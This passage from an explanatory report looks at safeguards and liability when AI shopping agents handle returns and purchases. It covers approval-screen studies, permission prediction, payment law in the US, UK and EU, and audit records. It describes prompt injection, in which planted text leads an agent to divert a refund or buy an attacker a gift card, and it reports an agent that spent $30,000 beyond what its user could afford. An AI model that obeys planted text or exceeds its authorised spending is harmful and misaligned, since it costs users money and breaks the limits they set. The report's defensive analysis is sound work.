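An itemised list from the shop would reveal the gift card. The attacker can hide the card from the shopper, but the shop has to know about it to send it.

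A total is even less useful for a plain return, because the refund is $80 whether it goes to the shopper's card or to the attacker's account.

### How often people refuse a dangerous request

Even a well-designed approval screen doesn't protect a shopper who taps "Approve" without reading it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how carefully people read permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command, which was never run, replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

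Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic says that auto mode, its automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Its figures also give the overlap between the two:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Asking the testers as well as running the automated check would have stopped only six more commands, and 110 would still have got through. Willison accepts that people tire of confirming actions and that the check is better than constant prompts, but he points to the 11% it missed.

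The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A return involves far fewer than 50 prompts, so fatigue matters less than the low initial refusal rate.

These figures probably don't apply directly to shopping. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a bad command, whereas the shopper would lose her own $80. "Refund to an account ending 9902" is also easier to understand than a line of code. Anthropic sells the automated check and had an interest in the result. Still, the only large test here went badly, so a maker that relies on the shopper to notice a changed refund destination should test whether she does.

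Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of individual permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. They may reject many of those plans because they dislike the approach rather than because they see a danger. Even so, people seem to pay more attention to a whole plan than to a request to approve a single step.

### Letting software predict the answer

Software can also reduce the number of prompts by learning how the user would answer them. Wu, Yang and colleagues tried this for requests to share data in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, a paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They recruited 205 people in the United States and asked them to imagine training a personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 permission questions by choosing one of these options: always share, share this once, refuse this once,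 or never share. Five questions included data that the task didn't need, and every question carried a warning that the agent might ask for too much.

No participant gave the right permission for every item, and only 18.7% gave it for at least 90% of items. Participants shared unneeded data 78.2% of the time when they believed it was necessary, and still shared it more than a third of the time when they recognized it was unnecessary.

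The researchers then built a model to predict each person's "always" and "never" answers from that person's earlier choices and the choices of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when they used only its most confident predictions, but those covered only about a quarter of the requests, so the user would have to answer the rest.

A prediction counts as correct here if it matches the answer the user would have given, so a model that perfectly copies a shopper who tends to share too much will also share too much. Participants disagreed most about items such as account credentials, payment details and bank account details, which are among the most sensitive in a return. The study covered only access to data, so it gives no direct evidence about approving actions such as a refund.

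### Asking every time, asking once or not asking

**Asking for approval at every step** gives the shopper the most control in theory. If a return takes about nine steps, as the shopping tasks in AgentDyn did, she gets about nine prompts and ends up doing much of the work she wanted to hand over. Most of the prompts are for harmless actions, such as opening the returns policy, so she gets used to tapping "Approve" without checking.

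**Asking only before steps that are hard to undo** would reduce this to one or two prompts. Meta's Muse does something similar for purchases, requiring separate approval for each one even if the shopper has already connected the store and saved a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Returns need approval at different steps. A rule about purchases would miss the choice of refund destination because it spends nothing, yet money sent to a stranger may be impossible to recover. Posting the shoes to a false address is also hard to reverse, but opening the return request usually isn't if the shop lets customers cancel.

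Automated review isn't subject to fatigue, and it can check steps the shopper never sees, such as a web request containing her home address. Anthropic announced in October that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several plans, so automated review is spreading beyond programming. However, Anthropic's published figures concern code, and reviewing a return would still require knowing where the shopper wanted the refund sent.

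For the shoes, the best arrangement is probably to show the shopper one approval screen with the five lines just before the agent submits the return. Ordinary software would then prevent the agent from departing from those values, and an automated check would look for data being sent out in the meantime. If the shop later offers an exchange or a smaller refund, the agent would have to show her a new screen. This arrangement takes her perhaps half a minute, and it fails if she doesn't read the screen.

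Approving the return may also hurt the shopper later. Media Drum World's *Meta’s Muse AI shopper* (2026) warns that a shopper who taps "yes" to a wrong order may find it harder to argue that the mistake was not hers. Her approval is fair evidence of what she wanted if she was shown five clear lines. It is much weaker evidence if she was shown only a total, but a bank or shop might still use it against her.

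### Who pays when the agent was misled

Text planted by an attacker can trick the agent into misusing its permissions. The agent might send the $80 refund to the attacker's account or buy him a $95 gift card with the card saved at the shop. Each company receives a request that looks like the shopper's, even though nobody has stolen her password.

The shopper argues that she asked for neither. Her bank can answer that she chose to let the agent act for her. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity company Nametag, told Kiplinger, "If you authorize AI to act, the banks view it as your responsibility."

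The retailer can argue that it followed an instruction from the customer's own account. If it has already paid $80 to the attacker and must also refund the shopper, it loses $80. With the gift card, it may face a chargeback, in which the card issuer takes the payment back from the retailer. The retailer's case is weaker if it sent a refund to a new account without any check.

Some retailers may prefer not to let agents handle refunds at all. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) suggests that a retailer might let an agent check an order's status but separately assess any feature that lets it start a return or request a refund.

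Most legal commentary on agents concerns purchases, so it applies much better to the gift card than to the diverted refund. Rules on unauthorised payments protect money that leaves the shopper's account. The refund never reached her account, so her claim is probably against the shop, for money it still owes her. It is unclear how a court would treat that claim when her own agent supplied the wrong account.

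#### United States

American law limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised payments if she notifies her bank properly. The limit is typically $50 for a credit card and up to $500 for a debit card, according to the law firm DWT's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). It is unclear whether a payment made by a misled agent counts as unauthorised.

Regulation E governs debit cards and bank transfers. In *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the law firm Goodwin says the law presumes that a transfer is authorised if the consumer gave an agent the credentials to make payments, even if the agent went beyond what she intended. Goodwin says this does not apply if the bank had notice that she had revoked the agent's authority, or if the bank broke its own security procedures. Goldberg and Lynham (2026) also warn that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes in *Agentic AI Payments*, a white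 paper produced with the Consumer Bankers Association.

The association represents banks, so its view is unsurprising, and not all lawyers share it. *New Reg E Liability* (Lande, 2026) argues that agents could dramatically increase what banks owe under the same rule. No federal guidance seems to have settled the matter. Chargeflow, which sells tools for handling payment disputes, had found no guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as of November 2026. It also notes that Regulation E does not specify whether an agent counts as a person with authority to move money.

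Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, treats a payment as authorised if whoever made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". That arguably includes a payment by an agent that exceeded its instructions. But Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* explains that a credit cardholder can also dispute a charge for goods that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed.

A shopper should lose no more than $50 if an attacker copies her card number and spends $5,000 himself, because he had no authority to use the card. But if he persuades her agent to spend the money for him, the bank can argue that she owes the full $5,000.

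Card networks may settle disputes over agents' payments before any court does. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* argues that private technical rules will determine how companies classify and dispute these payments. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* says that the split of liability between merchant, issuer and agent platform remains largely unresolved in cases beyond plain fraud.

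#### United Kingdom

Under British law, a payment provider has to refund an unauthorised payment unless it can prove that the payer was grossly negligent or intentionally deceptive, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Whether this rule covers a payment made by a misled agent depends on whether the agent exceeded the payer's authority. Malcolm Dowden of Pinsent Masons says the answer will depend on the rules in the Payment Services Regulations 2017 on consent, the payer's duty to follow the issuer's terms, and the allocation of liability.

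The UK government opened a review in July 2026 with its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026). The consultation's questions include how consent, authentication and liability should work when an agent pays, according to Linklaters' *UK to future proof payment services*.

Freshfields (2026) suggests the rules on authorised push payment fraud as a possible model. In this type of fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending him a bank transfer. The sending provider must reimburse the victim in most cases, up to £85,000, and the receiving provider covers half the cost. A misled agent is a close parallel because it is also tricked into making a payment that appears valid. However, Freshfields is a law firm, and no regulator has adopted its analogy.

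Other protections may not cover the shoes. Section 75 gives credit card customers a claim for faulty or missing goods, but it starts at £100, more than these shoes cost. Media Drum World reports that, according to the consumer group Which?, it is not yet known whether Section 75 or chargeback would cover purchases made through an AI platform.

A British shopper may have a better claim against the agent's maker than an American one. The UK consumer regulator, the CMA (2026), says that consumer protection law applies to personal agents such as Muse and that their terms must be fair. *Meta's UK rollout for its Muse AI agent* (Bambridge, 2026) compares Muse's US and British terms and finds far more protection in the British version. El Balad's summary of the comparison, *ميتا تتحمل مسؤولية قانونية أكبر عن أخطاء وكيل الذكاء الاصطناعي «ميوز»*, gives the details. In the US, Meta limits its liability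 to $250, except for its own gross negligence, deliberate misconduct or fraud, and disclaims losses from the agent's unauthorised actions as far as the law allows. The British terms have no such limit, and Meta must use reasonable skill and care. No court has yet decided what that standard requires when an agent acts on planted text.

#### European Union

According to Ashurst, British and EU payment rules both recognise a commercial agent who acts for a payer, but neither was written with AI in that role in mind.

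A new EU regulation may help the shopper. According to Linklaters' *PSD3 breakthrough*, it will treat a transaction that a fraudster initiates or changes as unauthorised and make the payment provider liable. The shopper could argue that planted text that replaces the payee is such a change. The provider could reply that her agent made the payment and the fraudster only supplied false information.

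She can't use that argument yet, because most of the regulation won't apply until 21 months after it enters into force (Mondaq, *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*), which means early 2028 at the soonest. Member states' ambassadors approved the package on 22 April 2026 (Agence Europe, *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026).

### American Express's promise to cover agent errors

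In April 2026, American Express announced what it called an industry-first commitment to protect cardholders from errors by registered agents. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* limits this protection to cardholders who have a US credit card from the company and whose agent is registered with it and uses its software. The cardholder must also have authenticated a record of what she wanted to buy, and American Express must have received that record. If the purchase differs from the record, she can claim the full amount and other reasonable charges that the error caused.

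Suppose the shopper's record for the shoe exchange allows one named pair for an extra $15, and planted text makes the agent buy a $300 coat. The terms define an error as a departure from her record, whatever caused it, so this purchase should be covered. A claim over a request for "the best" running shoes might not be, because American Express may reject claims that depend on a subjective word. The cover would also fail if the attacker influenced the record before she approved it, because the purchase would then match the record.

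The protection has two drawbacks for returns. The shopper must first try to return the wrong purchase, where possible, so if an agent mishandles one return, she has to attempt another. And the terms cover charges, so they don't appear to help if the agent sends an $80 refund to a stranger.

Kiplinger reported in November that American Express was the only credit card provider offering such protection. In May, the company's own page still described the protection as planned, with full terms to follow. A shopper should check that it has started and covers her agent before relying on it.

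### The missing record of authority

Any of these claims requires evidence of what the shopper told the agent to do. The Fortune article *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one. The retailer has a record of the order from the user's account, the agent's maker has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the instruction.

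One problem is that an access token can remain valid after the request that led to it is finished. The user may have let the agent make purchases weeks earlier. The agent's maker has the instruction not to buy, but the retailer sees only a valid token and completes the sale.

Luitel sets out five requirements for closing the gap:

1. A signed record ties the user's account to a particular agent and task.
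2. The record contains limits for that task, which the user has seen and approved.
3. A reference number for the task travels with every request, so that each company can find its part of the story.
4. Someone checks the limits before each action.
5. Each company keeps its records in a form that reveals later changes.

In the running shoes example, the signed record would carry the same limits as a token for one return, so the shop could refuse to send the refund to the attacker's account. If the shop paid without checking the record, the shopper could show that the refund broke her instruction and that the shop could have known. Without the record, her evidence would be a chat log held by the agent's maker, and the shop could point to a form that appears to come from her.

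AP2 supplies some of this evidence for purchases, but Luitel points out that it doesn't specify who bears a loss or how long each company must keep the evidence. The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records, but it would not expressly require a chain of evidence across the companies involved. The US standards agency, NIST, is working on agents' identity and permissions, but it proposes to start with agents inside organisations and leave consumers' agents for later.

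A log won't always settle who is responsible for a loss. Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a technology start-up, asked an agent to get him a speaking slot at Davos, and it secured one for $30,000, which he couldn't afford, according to CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*. A complete log would show that he asked for a slot, but it wouldn't show that the agent had disobeyed him unless he had also set a price limit.

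Revoking an agent's permissions limits what it can do next. In Help Net Security's *As AI agents start making purchases, security teams must rethink risk*, Donald Kossmann of Chargebacks911, a company that handles payment disputes, recommends expiry dates for permissions and a way to stop an agent immediately, though he is speaking mainly about businesses. For a return, the permission could expire when the refund arrives.

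Revoking access won't recover $80 that has already gone to the attacker, but it can affect who pays for later losses. According to Goodwin, a US bank loses its usual defence once it has notice that the agent's authority has ended, so the shopper should tell her bank as well as disconnect the agent, and keep a dated copy of the message.
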